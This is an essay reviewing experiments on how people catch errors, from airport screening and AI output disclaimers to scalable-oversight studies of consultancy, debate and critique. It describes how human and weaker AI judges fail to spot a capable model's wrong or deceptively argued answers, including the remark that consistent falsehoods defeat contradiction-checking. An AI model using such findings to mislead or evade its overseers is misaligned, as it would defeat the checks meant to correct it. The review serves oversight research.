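Like radiologists, airport screeners rarely encounter what they are looking for, and nobody learns about most of the weapons they miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener responds as usual and then learns that the weapon was not real. This measures how often screeners catch a known threat during ordinary work, as the inserted mammograms did in Boston.

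It might also improve detection by making threats seem more common. Tai and colleagues cite experiments with professional searchers in which raising the number of targets above real-world levels weakened the low-prevalence effect. In one of these experiments, published in 2013, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners detected more threats when half of the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. After a block with many threats and full feedback, they also did better on another block with few threats than they had at the start, and were more willing to report a threat.

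These screeners were taking their final evaluation after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts through months of work. It also doesn't test threat image projection, which spreads a few fictional weapons over a shift instead of presenting many in a short burst. If test images appear in only 1% or 2% of bags, threats are still rare enough to cause a strong low-prevalence effect in laboratory studies.

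An airport could test whether the number of test images affects detection by varying it between similar checkpoints and comparing hits on a fixed set of images. It would also need to count how many harmless bags the screeners stopped. Even then, the hit rate would apply only to the weapons in the software's library, and screeners might learn to recognise those pictures without getting better at finding a real weapon they have never seen.

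## Experiments that warn people about errors in AI output

Radiologists and fingerprint examiners know that people rely on them to notice problems. People who ask a chatbot a question usually just want to book a flight or understand a symptom, and their only instruction to look for errors may be a line of small print near the answer. Researchers have tested whether such warnings help, and whether telling people where a system tends to fail works better.

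### Scepticism, checking and reliance

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to plausible but false answers from AI. They separate three things that earlier studies often treated as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, though a person can do this and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

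The review mentions a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. In that situation, one customer might doubt the answer but act on it anyway. Another might search the website and miss the right page, and a third might ignore the chatbot without checking whether it was right. Researchers who recorded only the final decision would wrongly count the first two customers as having suspected nothing and the third as having found the error.

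All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When a warning does not change people's decisions, it is therefore often unclear whether they ignored it, failed to check the AI output, or checked it and found no errors.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies had tested it. The review's table leaves out the experiment that showed perhaps the clearest benefit from a general warning, so the evidence is slightly more mixed than it appears there.

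### A warning beside every answer

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to answer 54 general-knowledge questions truthfully, then had it write two false versions of each answer: a minor fabrication that changed a detail and a major one that was more blatant. In one example, a colour was white in the true answer, pale violet in the minor fabrication and neon green in the major one, which also called this a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

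Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of them saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Participants were counted as detecting a false answer if they rated it 1 or 2.

| Kind of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Detected, no warning | Detected, warning |
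|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning raised the average number of false answers people detected from 4.4 to 5.3 out of 12. Warned participants still missed two-thirds of the minor fabrications.

This small improvement seems to be a real gain in sensitivity. If the warning had only made people stricter, they should also have rated true answers lower, but those ratings hardly changed. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for that change of roughly −0.08 to 0.12 points, which excludes a fall as large as the 0.16-point fall in ratings of minor fabrications. The warning may have prompted people to compare the answers with things they already knew. Nahar and colleagues note that extra motivation can't improve detection without enough ability or prior knowledge,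 and that their relatively educated participants may have had more of both than most people.

The comparison group had some reason to suspect errors, because everyone had to rate the accuracy of every answer. Participants also learned that the texts were machine-generated and might contain fabrications. If they learned this before the ratings, the experiment compared one warning with 19. It could then underestimate how much a warning would help someone who had never considered that the answers might be wrong.

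The warning had a smaller effect on what people did with the answers. People could click buttons to like, dislike or share each answer. Those who saw the warning disliked 31% of answers, compared with 27% in the other group, and the increase was confined to false answers. But the warning made no significant difference to how many false answers they liked or shared.

### Warnings that left decisions unchanged

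In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students read descriptions of three patients and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that always argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. Half of the students also saw ChatGPT's standard warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

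Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have had a moderate effect in either direction. The warning also had little room to reduce reliance, because the students rarely followed the advice. They gave it about half the average weight that people gave advice in earlier research of this kind. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that another reason for caution made no difference.

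Their result is weak evidence about error detection because they deliberately included signs of both diagnoses in each case. The AI's advice therefore wasn't clearly wrong, and a more careful student had no error to find. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who got the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't (p = 0.059). The warning may have made some students think harder about the advice without changing their decision, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

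Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same warning about ChatGPT on people who read a one-sided article written by ChatGPT. The article argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that lower taxes on companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the policy. The first experiment had 603 participants in six groups, so about 100 people saw the warning. The warning changed neither their trust in AI nor the article's influence on their views.

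Another group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI can be biased or invent facts. They trusted AI-generated information less than people who read only the article did, but the article influenced them just as much.

A second experiment, with 620 people, used an article full of invented experts and statistics, and a longer explanation that mentioned both. Trust fell again, but the article's influence did not fall significantly. A correction after the article did reduce its influence. The correction told people that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the policy. People who received both the explanation and the correction were not significantly more favourable to the policy than people who had never read the article.

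The estimated effects were 0.25 standard deviations for the explanation and 0.36 for the correction. The difference between them was not significant, so the data don't show that corrections work and warnings don't. Spearing and colleagues also did not have anyone read a sound article after the explanation. If the flawed article's influence had fallen, we wouldn't know whether people had become better at recognising bad arguments or less willing to believe anything by an AI.

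Warnings could even reassure some people. In a survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that some took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits.

### A reminder to verify

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured how people responded to good and bad advice. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two photographs of jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from the AI model GPT-4o and answered again. The experimenters chose in advance whether the advice would be right or wrong.

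One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that ended with a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information". A third saw advice with highlighting on words the model had been less certain of, and a fourth saw advice that only implied an answer. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. Rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, and rejecting correct advice counts as a false alarm. The hit and false alarm rates are used to calculate d' and c.

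| Form of the advice | Wrong advice rejected | Good advice rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Answer only implied | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting mostly made people more willing to reject advice, whether good or wrong. The disclaimer seems to have helped people tell wrong advice from good, since they rejected more of the wrong advice and slightly less of the good advice.

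There are reasons to doubt this improvement, however. The result depends on only two questions, with about 170 judgements in each group. Bo and colleagues compared each of the three altered forms with plain advice on their main measure of appropriate reliance, once for the logic questions and at three cut-offs for the beans. Of those 12 comparisons, only the disclaimer's effect on the logic questions was significant (p = 0.04), and one significant result in 12 could easily occur by chance. People who saw the disclaimer also spent about as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice, so they can't have done much extra checking.

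On the bean task, the disclaimer made people move less towards the AI's estimate on average, but they did not get significantly better at distinguishing helpful from unhelpful advice. Their final answers were no more accurate on either task.

### Why similar warnings had different effects

These experiments differed in the wording of the warning, in what people were trying to do, and in whether they could check the answer.

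| Experiment | Warning | Task | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | May be inaccurate about people, places or facts | Rate the accuracy of answers | General knowledge |
| Kıyak and colleagues | Can make mistakes, check important information | Keep or change a diagnosis | Medical knowledge, but an ambiguous case |
| Spearing and colleagues, first experiment | Same as above | Give opinions on an economic policy | Usually only slight knowledge of the subject |
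| Bo and colleagues, logic | Remember to verify this information | Keep or change an answer | The question itself |
| Bo and colleagues, beans | Same as above | Keep or change an estimate | A photograph with many beans hidden |

Wording may explain some of the differences. "People, places, or facts" is at least more specific about what could be wrong than "can make mistakes." But Bo and colleagues used the same disclaimer for both tasks and found a benefit in only one, so if that benefit was real, something other than wording must also matter.

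The task probably matters more. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to judge accuracy after every answer, so they had to act on any doubts they had. Spearing and colleagues told participants that the study was about how they process information on economic affairs. Those participants didn't have to decide whether the article was true, and truth-default theory suggests that most people wouldn't have done so unprompted. The same small-print warning may therefore do more for a person whose job is to check answers than for the ordinary user it is meant to protect.

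People must also be able to act on their doubts. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their readers had become more sceptical of AI but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so anyone who tried to "verify" the advice could only reread it and the question. Similarly, in the experiments on lying, suspicion helped little when people had nothing to check.

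Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment by Kim and colleagues that supports this explanation. People relied more on an AI's answers, right or wrong, when it explained them, and relied less on its wrong answers when it cited sources. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

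None of the experiments in the table varied these three features separately, so we can't say how much each contributed. A direct test would give all participants the same warning, ask only some to judge accuracy, and let only some open the relevant sources. It would also record who opened them.

The AI models in most of these experiments are now several generations old. The experimenters chose the errors and how often they appeared, which limits how much the models' age affects detection rates. But current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the 32% of minor fabrications that warned participants detected is probably a better guide to how many errors people would catch today than the 57% of major ones. Nahar and colleagues expected newer models to make little difference, partly because larger versions of GPT-2 had written fake news that was only slightly more credible. But GPT-2 was already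 old when they wrote, so this is weak evidence about today's models.

People have also seen far more of these disclaimers since 2024. Bo and colleagues expected a fixed disclaimer to work best for new or occasional users, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary.

### Telling people where a system fails

A description of a system's typical failures gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images and identifying birds. Some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the same answers with descriptions of the AI's weak points.

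Each participant judged 30 items. The experimenters said the AI was 90% accurate, but 10 of the items came from two difficult categories, and the AI was right only 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other. On those items, the third group of participants saw a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The other 20 items had no note, and the AI was right on 19 of them.

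On the reviews and the birds, but not the satellite images, people with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. Blanchard and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as better verification of errors in all three tasks. Adding the descriptions to the AI's answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task. It significantly improved accuracy in only one of the six difficult groups, pictures of two similar species of woodpecker. In that group, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and the descriptions removed that harm.

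The hotel reviews show how hard it can be to use such information. The AI was right about only one in five reviews that contained more than three exclamation marks. Since a review was either genuine or fake, anyone who believed the note could have been right about four in five of these reviews by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Participants didn't do this often enough to improve their accuracy significantly. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People working alone were right about only 56% of reviews, so participants could not rely much on their own judgement either.

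Similarly, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that someone can correctly expect the AI to fail and still not know the answer. They were discussing a 2023 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues that taught people which kinds of exam question GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. People's answers with the AI's help did not become more accurate.

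They therefore repeated the lesson with 20 people, but asked them only whether they would use the AI for each question. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when it would fail, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). However, participants saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and there was no comparison group that answered the questions twice without the lesson. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

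The lesson raised people's accuracy in predicting failures from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but lowered it from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people sometimes matched a question to a description that didn't apply. They also found that the automatically generated descriptions in the 2023 experiment were probably too inaccurate. A description of a system's failures can therefore mislead people as well as help them, and it needs to be revised whenever the system changes.

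People also learn about a system by watching it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI to generate diagrams, and the experimenters made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Participants did not react significantly more strongly to failures on easy tasks than to failures on hard ones, although failing an easy task might seem a stronger reason for distrust. A person who stops using an AI also gives up its correct answers, so using it less is different from noticing its mistakes.

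### Experts who know the AI may be wrong

Trained experts can still be misled by errors in AI output. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did. Those offered output with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered output without them. The training may have reduced the harm, but the trial can't show by how much because it had no group of untrained physicians.

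The *EduPanel* experiment used a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 educational videos by themselves on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, with the instruction that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy". They did not know that the researchers had altered 34 of the 120 scores, each by at least two points on a five-point scale. The analysis used the 26 altered scores whose errors a viewer could confirm from the video.

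The experts missed more than half of these errors, though they had unusually good conditions for catching them. They could check every score against the video, and their whole task was to evaluate it. The catch rate given earlier (44%, with 10% false alarms) combines 51% for planted scores that were too generous and 40% for those that were too harsh, but only nine planted scores were too generous. Everyone received the instruction, so we don't know whether they would have caught fewer without it.

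A lack of knowledge also limited the experts. One video about cell division placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they scored the video alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI pointed out the mistake. An instruction to verify would hardly have helped experts who didn't know the correct stage, unless they looked it up.

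In *EduPanel*, experts rated first and seldom revised their ratings after seeing the AI's scores. Even when a false AI score had been planted, they revised only 21% of the time. Keeping the original rating is often the right response, since an expert who spots a false score has no reason to change a rating made before seeing it, though *EduPanel* presents the low revision rate as a gap between noticing errors and acting on them. The planted scores can't have moved more than 21% of these ratings in the wrong direction. These experts may have been better protected than most users, because someone who consults an AI before forming an opinion has no earlier judgement to return to.

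Their objections could still help identify scores that need a second look, but how much they help depends on how often the AI is wrong. About a quarter of the scores in the analysis were planted errors. If only 50 of 1,000 scores were wrong and an expert disputed wrong and correct scores at the same rates as before, they would dispute 22 of the wrong scores and 95 of the correct ones, so about four in five objections would be mistaken.

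## Experiments on human judges in AI oversight research

The teachers in *EduPanel* who accepted a wrong explanation of cell division lacked the knowledge to question it. People will often be in that position when an AI system is more capable than they are in a subject. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight, because the method of supervision has to keep working as they become more capable. Developers also train AI models on people's judgements, so a model can learn to repeat the mistakes its judges approve.

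In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe a way to study scalable oversight with existing models. Their method follows sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters choose a task that an AI does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and the experimenters then use experts or an answer key to check how well they did.

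Participants in these experiments can't easily tell when the AI is wrong, so their beliefs about how often it is wrong may strongly affect which of its outputs they accept. Different experimental designs encourage very different beliefs.

### What judges know about the AI's errors

| Design | What the judge has reason to expect | How often the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy: an AI argues for the answer it favours | The AI is usually right, if it is a capable one | As often as it errs on those questions |
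| Consultancy: the experimenter assigns the AI an answer to defend | Unclear, unless the experimenter explains the assignment | Half the time |
| Debate: two AIs defend opposite answers | One of the two is defending a falsehood | One debater, every time |
| Critique: an AI points out faults in a piece of work | The work has flaws to find | Depends on the work |

A judge who knows that a coin toss decided which answer the adviser would defend should consider only the adviser's reasons. If the adviser chose its own answer and is usually right, its choice is good evidence even without its reasons. A judge who isn't told how the adviser's answer was chosen has to guess which situation applies.

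Judges in a debate are in much the same position as the evaluators in the first section who were told "This answer contains a mistake". They are right to believe that one of the debaters is defending a falsehood, and can be wrong only about which one.

### When the AI is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that the AI was usually right. In their first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered on their own, then questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They were not allowed to use the internet.

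The instructions said the assistant was "right most of the time, but not always", and a comprehension question checked that people had understood this. The instructions also suggested ways to catch mistakes, such as asking about specific facts or restarting the conversation to see whether the assistant contradicted its earlier answers.

The researchers chose each participant's four questions so that the AI's direct answer was right on exactly three. Participants were right 55% of the time by themselves and 71% of the time after using the AI. Anyone who had accepted all the AI's direct answers would have scored 75%, significantly more than participants scored with the AI. Telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

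People reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI got wrong (37.5%). Given their overall score, they must have rejected about 18% of its correct answers. Treating the AI's wrong answers as the flawed items gives a d' of about 0.60 and a c of about 0.62.

These figures suggest that people would have scored higher if they had deferred more, even though the study's main concern is that they deferred too much. Overruling wrong answers gained them about 9 percentage points, but overruling correct ones lost them about 13. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c for someone with this d' is about 1.8, which means accepting almost all of the AI's answers. That policy would score slightly above 75% but catch only about 6% of the AI's mistakes. The highest score and the most useful oversight therefore require different behaviour, and instructing people only to "answer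 correctly" encourages them to defer.

The 37.5% also overstates how well people detected errors. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found that in 20, the AI had supported the correct answer this time, without overtly contradicting itself later. In 40 others, people had got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose false claims are consistent with one another.

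### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants in this study also read an AI-written argument for each answer before asking questions. The idea came partly from the research on considering the opposite described earlier. The arguments reduced deference to the AI. The odds people assigned to the AI's direct answer typically rose about threefold between their first and final estimates if they had read both arguments, and about fivefold if they had not.

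People who read both arguments were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. People who read both scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their probability estimates were less accurate on average. Recchia and colleagues point out that the other group was more confident in the AI, which helped that group's estimates because the AI was usually right.

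The group with the arguments also received a warning that, because only one answer could be correct, "at least one of the arguments has at least one problem". The warning gave bad logic and made-up facts as examples, and added that both arguments might be flawed. The study therefore can't show whether people became more willing to overrule the AI because they had read the opposing argument or because they had been told to expect a fault. A group that received the same two arguments without the warning would help separate these effects.

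### Why an earlier experiment was more encouraging

Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI scored about 10 percentage points higher than the AI alone, and up to 36 points higher than people alone. Their participants answered exam questions from many subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. Recchia and colleagues adapted the instructions from this experiment for their own, so the wording of the instructions is probably not the main reason the two studies' results differ.

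The earlier experiment had only five participants for each of its two tasks, and each participant answered 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person per task from the results because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the AI. Those two people had scored 84% and 89% without the AI, far above the others and above the AI's best result. The requirement is reasonable, but it leaves only four people per task in the results.

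A person and an AI can also do better together without the person judging the AI's answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions on a two-choice test and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. If they answer the questions they know and accept an AI's answers on the others, and the AI is right on 75% of those, the pair will score 85%.

Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy when they reanalysed the earlier data. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8. This suggests that cross-examination was not the main source of people's success. It doesn't show that questioning the AI made them less accurate, since harder questions probably led to longer conversations. The questions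 about stories showed no such pattern, so the strategy may not explain those results.

The strategy depends on people knowing things the AI doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve. Recchia and colleagues chose specialised subjects to limit this advantage. Their result was less encouraging and more typical. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

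### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

The second study by Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. It recruited 106 freelancers who had completed a short version of the task satisfactorily. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question.

The judges estimated how likely each answer was to be correct before seeing the AI's answer, again after reading its answer and reasoning, and once more after their research. The instructions said that the AI, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

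On average, people became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, a wrong answer about a legal case might rest on several correct statements about the law and one mistaken step.

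Alternatively, the evidence itself may have been misleading. The AI may have failed on these questions because the most accessible sources point towards the wrong answer. If so, a researcher with no prior belief could also have become more confident in that answer. The research was still of some use, because by the end people had moved less towards the AI's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

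Comparing these participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answer could separate the effect of confirmation bias from that of misleading evidence. In a small addition to the main experiment, ten people worked without the AI's answer and averaged 73%, almost the same as the 73–74% for people who saw it. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points instead of 4 to 6, and two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Seeing the AI's answers may have pulled the scores of both weak and strong researchers towards the AI's own 75%, but ten people are too few to establish this. It is also impossible to tell from overall scores whether people who hadn't seen the AI's wrong answers were less likely to choose them.

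Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions to research, written by the same AI, such as what a particular Lojban word means. The list resembled a targeted instruction but did not improve accuracy. People with the list moved as far towards the AI's wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards its right ones. The list therefore seems to have made them doubt right answers more without helping them catch more errors. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help a non-expert, so the result is better evidence about poor guidance than about guidance in general.

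In the first group of participants to finish, those with the list scored significantly lower, 72% compared with 74%. The disadvantage disappeared in a later group, which had somewhat different instructions and earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers. But the later group had only 39 people, and the researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear what removed the disadvantage.

### What these studies can't separate

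Neither study varied what people heard about the AI's reliability. Everyone heard that it was right "most of the time," so the results don't show whether that statement caused any of their deference. People might have trusted a fluent AI just as much, or more, with no information about its accuracy. The phrase is also vague enough that one person could take it to mean 60% and another 95%.

An experiment could isolate the effect of expected accuracy by showing all evaluators the same AI answers but telling different groups that 50%, 75% or 95% were correct, as Street did with the share of honest speakers. It would also need a group that was given no figure, which Street's experiment lacked.

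Judges may form such expectations even if nobody states them. Recchia and colleagues describe an "implicit consultancy effect", in which a judge knows or can guess what an AI would say before formal checking begins. For example, someone evaluating a company's best model will probably assume it is good at most things, and hiding its answer would do little to remove that assumption.

### An adviser that is wrong half the time

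Most research on debate compares it with an adviser that defends the wrong answer in half of the trials. Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where human judges answered questions about a text they couldn't read in full. Judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they questioned a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a similar advantage for debate with human and AI judges.

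In these experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so an honest debater could supply evidence that a dishonest one left out. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' study arose because a single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Debate has less of an advantage when judges can read the text themselves.

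The 50% error rate gives researchers equal numbers of right and wrong answers to compare and prevents judges from doing well by agreeing with everything. But it can reverse how a method compares with simple deference. The table shows this for the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study, assuming they would overrule 37.5% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones at every error rate.

| Share of the AI's answers that are wrong | Score for accepting every answer | Score for these judges |
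|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 78% |
| 25% | 75% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The same judges appear to fail when the AI is wrong a quarter of the time and to succeed when it is wrong half the time, with a break-even point at about 32%. As in the Park–Levine model, the scores depend on the mixture, though real judges might behave differently at the three error rates, especially if they knew the rate.

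Debate also starts with an advantage because its judges always hear the case for the correct answer. Signal detection theory gives an idea of how large this advantage is. Suppose that false arguments seem more wrong than true ones by d' on average, and that the debaters' impressions on the judge are independent. Someone who hears one argument, equally likely to be true or false, does best with a threshold at the midpoint. Someone who hears both can reject whichever seems worse. The difference between the two impressions has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, so the best possible scores are:

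accuracy with one argument = Φ(d'/2)

accuracy with two arguments = Φ(d'/√2)

Here Φ is the inverse of the function z, and gives the share of the area under the standard normal curve that lies below a point. With a d' of 1, the judge is right 69% of the time after one argument and 76% after two. Judges would therefore be 7 percentage points more accurate with debate even if the debaters' criticisms of each other didn't help them. A fairer comparison would show the second group of judges two arguments written separately, without rebuttals.

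Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to evaluating scalable oversight methods by the judge's accuracy. In a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who always accepted its answer would therefore be more than 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

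They propose comparing how strongly a judge believes an AI that argues for the truth with how strongly the same judge believes one that argues for a falsehood:

score difference = log(belief in the true answer when the AI argues for it) − log(belief in the false answer when the AI argues for it)

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, and it is zero for the judge who believes everything. Like d', this measure depends on how a judge responds to true and false claims, not on how common each kind is. Researchers therefore don't have to choose between an artificial error rate and the model's natural one, though a judge's expectations about the error rate could still affect both probabilities.

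### A recent experiment on debate with people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a single adviser without hiding a text from the judges. They asked people which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted existing supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. People gave an answer, read or took part in a discussion with Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. The experiments had 507 participants, some of whom discussed the question with other judges.

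| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | 58 | 68 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 |

Debate improved accuracy significantly, while the single adviser only made people more confident. But the groups started 10 percentage points apart, which makes the contrast look larger than it was. Their final scores differed by about 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 24, so this experiment doesn't show that people judge better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

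After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. With a single adviser, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. The adviser changed more minds, but about equally often in each direction, as one would expect from a persuasive adviser that defends each statement half the time.

An adviser with a more realistic error rate could have reversed the comparison. Suppose that everyone who switched moved to the adviser's side, and that the adviser argued for the correct side with 40 of the 80 people. It would then have persuaded 40% of its listeners to switch when it was right and 45% when it was wrong. If it had been right three-quarters of the time, the same persuasiveness would have raised accuracy from 51% to about 70%, well above the 58% after a debate, without making people any better at noticing when the adviser was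 wrong.

Carro and colleagues also looked at what people believed about the general subject beforehand, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed. After a debate, the share who chose the right statement rose from 20% to 44% among those with a false belief and from 62% to 70% among those with a true belief. Both changes could be due to chance, and those with a false belief had more room to improve. After the debate, people with a false belief were still wrong more often than right, so hearing both sides did not fully overcome their prior beliefs.

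Combining separate judgements worked better than discussion. When the researchers grouped people in threes after the experiment and took each group's majority view, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. In a separate condition, people read a debate and then discussed the question with one another. Their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Letting reviewers confer may therefore make a team more confident without helping it catch more errors.

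### Asking judges to find flaws

In critique experiments, people look for faults instead of choosing an answer. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) had evaluators check summaries of texts. The evaluators found about 50% more flaws when they also saw an AI's critique than when they worked alone, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

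People looked for flaws both with and without the critique, so the gain came from the critique, not from an instruction to be critical. An AI's critique works like a targeted instruction because it names a fault that the evaluator can check against the text. But the number of flaws found can't show whether people also accepted more objections to sound passages.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) tested AI critics on AI-written code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises this research and that of Saunders and colleagues as showing that critiques help people find flaws but can also report problems that don't exist. An invented problem could mislead an evaluator in the same way as a red box around healthy tissue on a mammogram, and could also use up the time they needed to find a real one.

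The instruction to find flaws may make this worse, because evaluators who are unsure about a critic's objection see accepting it as success at their task and rejecting it as failure. To measure the effect, an experiment could give all evaluators the same critiques, including some of sound work, but ask half of them to find flaws and the other half to decide whether each objection is correct.

A judge can also reject bad work for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* notes that research on oversight has focused far more on whether judges give the right verdict than on whether they identify the real problem. It provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts have either confirmed that each solution is sound or marked its errors. With such material, researchers can require judges to name the fault, as Braz and colleagues did in their code review experiments.

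### Experiments that use AI judges

Much of the recent research replaces the human judge with a weaker AI model, which makes large experiments affordable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only AI judges, as did the studies by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues each used both human and AI judges.

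Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an adviser that is wrong half the time is probably easy to beat. When they let the AI choose its own answer, debate had no consistent overall advantage over hearing that AI alone. With debate, the AI judges were more accurate when the adviser was wrong but less accurate when it was right. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in people who read arguments for both answers, except that these human judges did not appear to lose accuracy when the AI was right.

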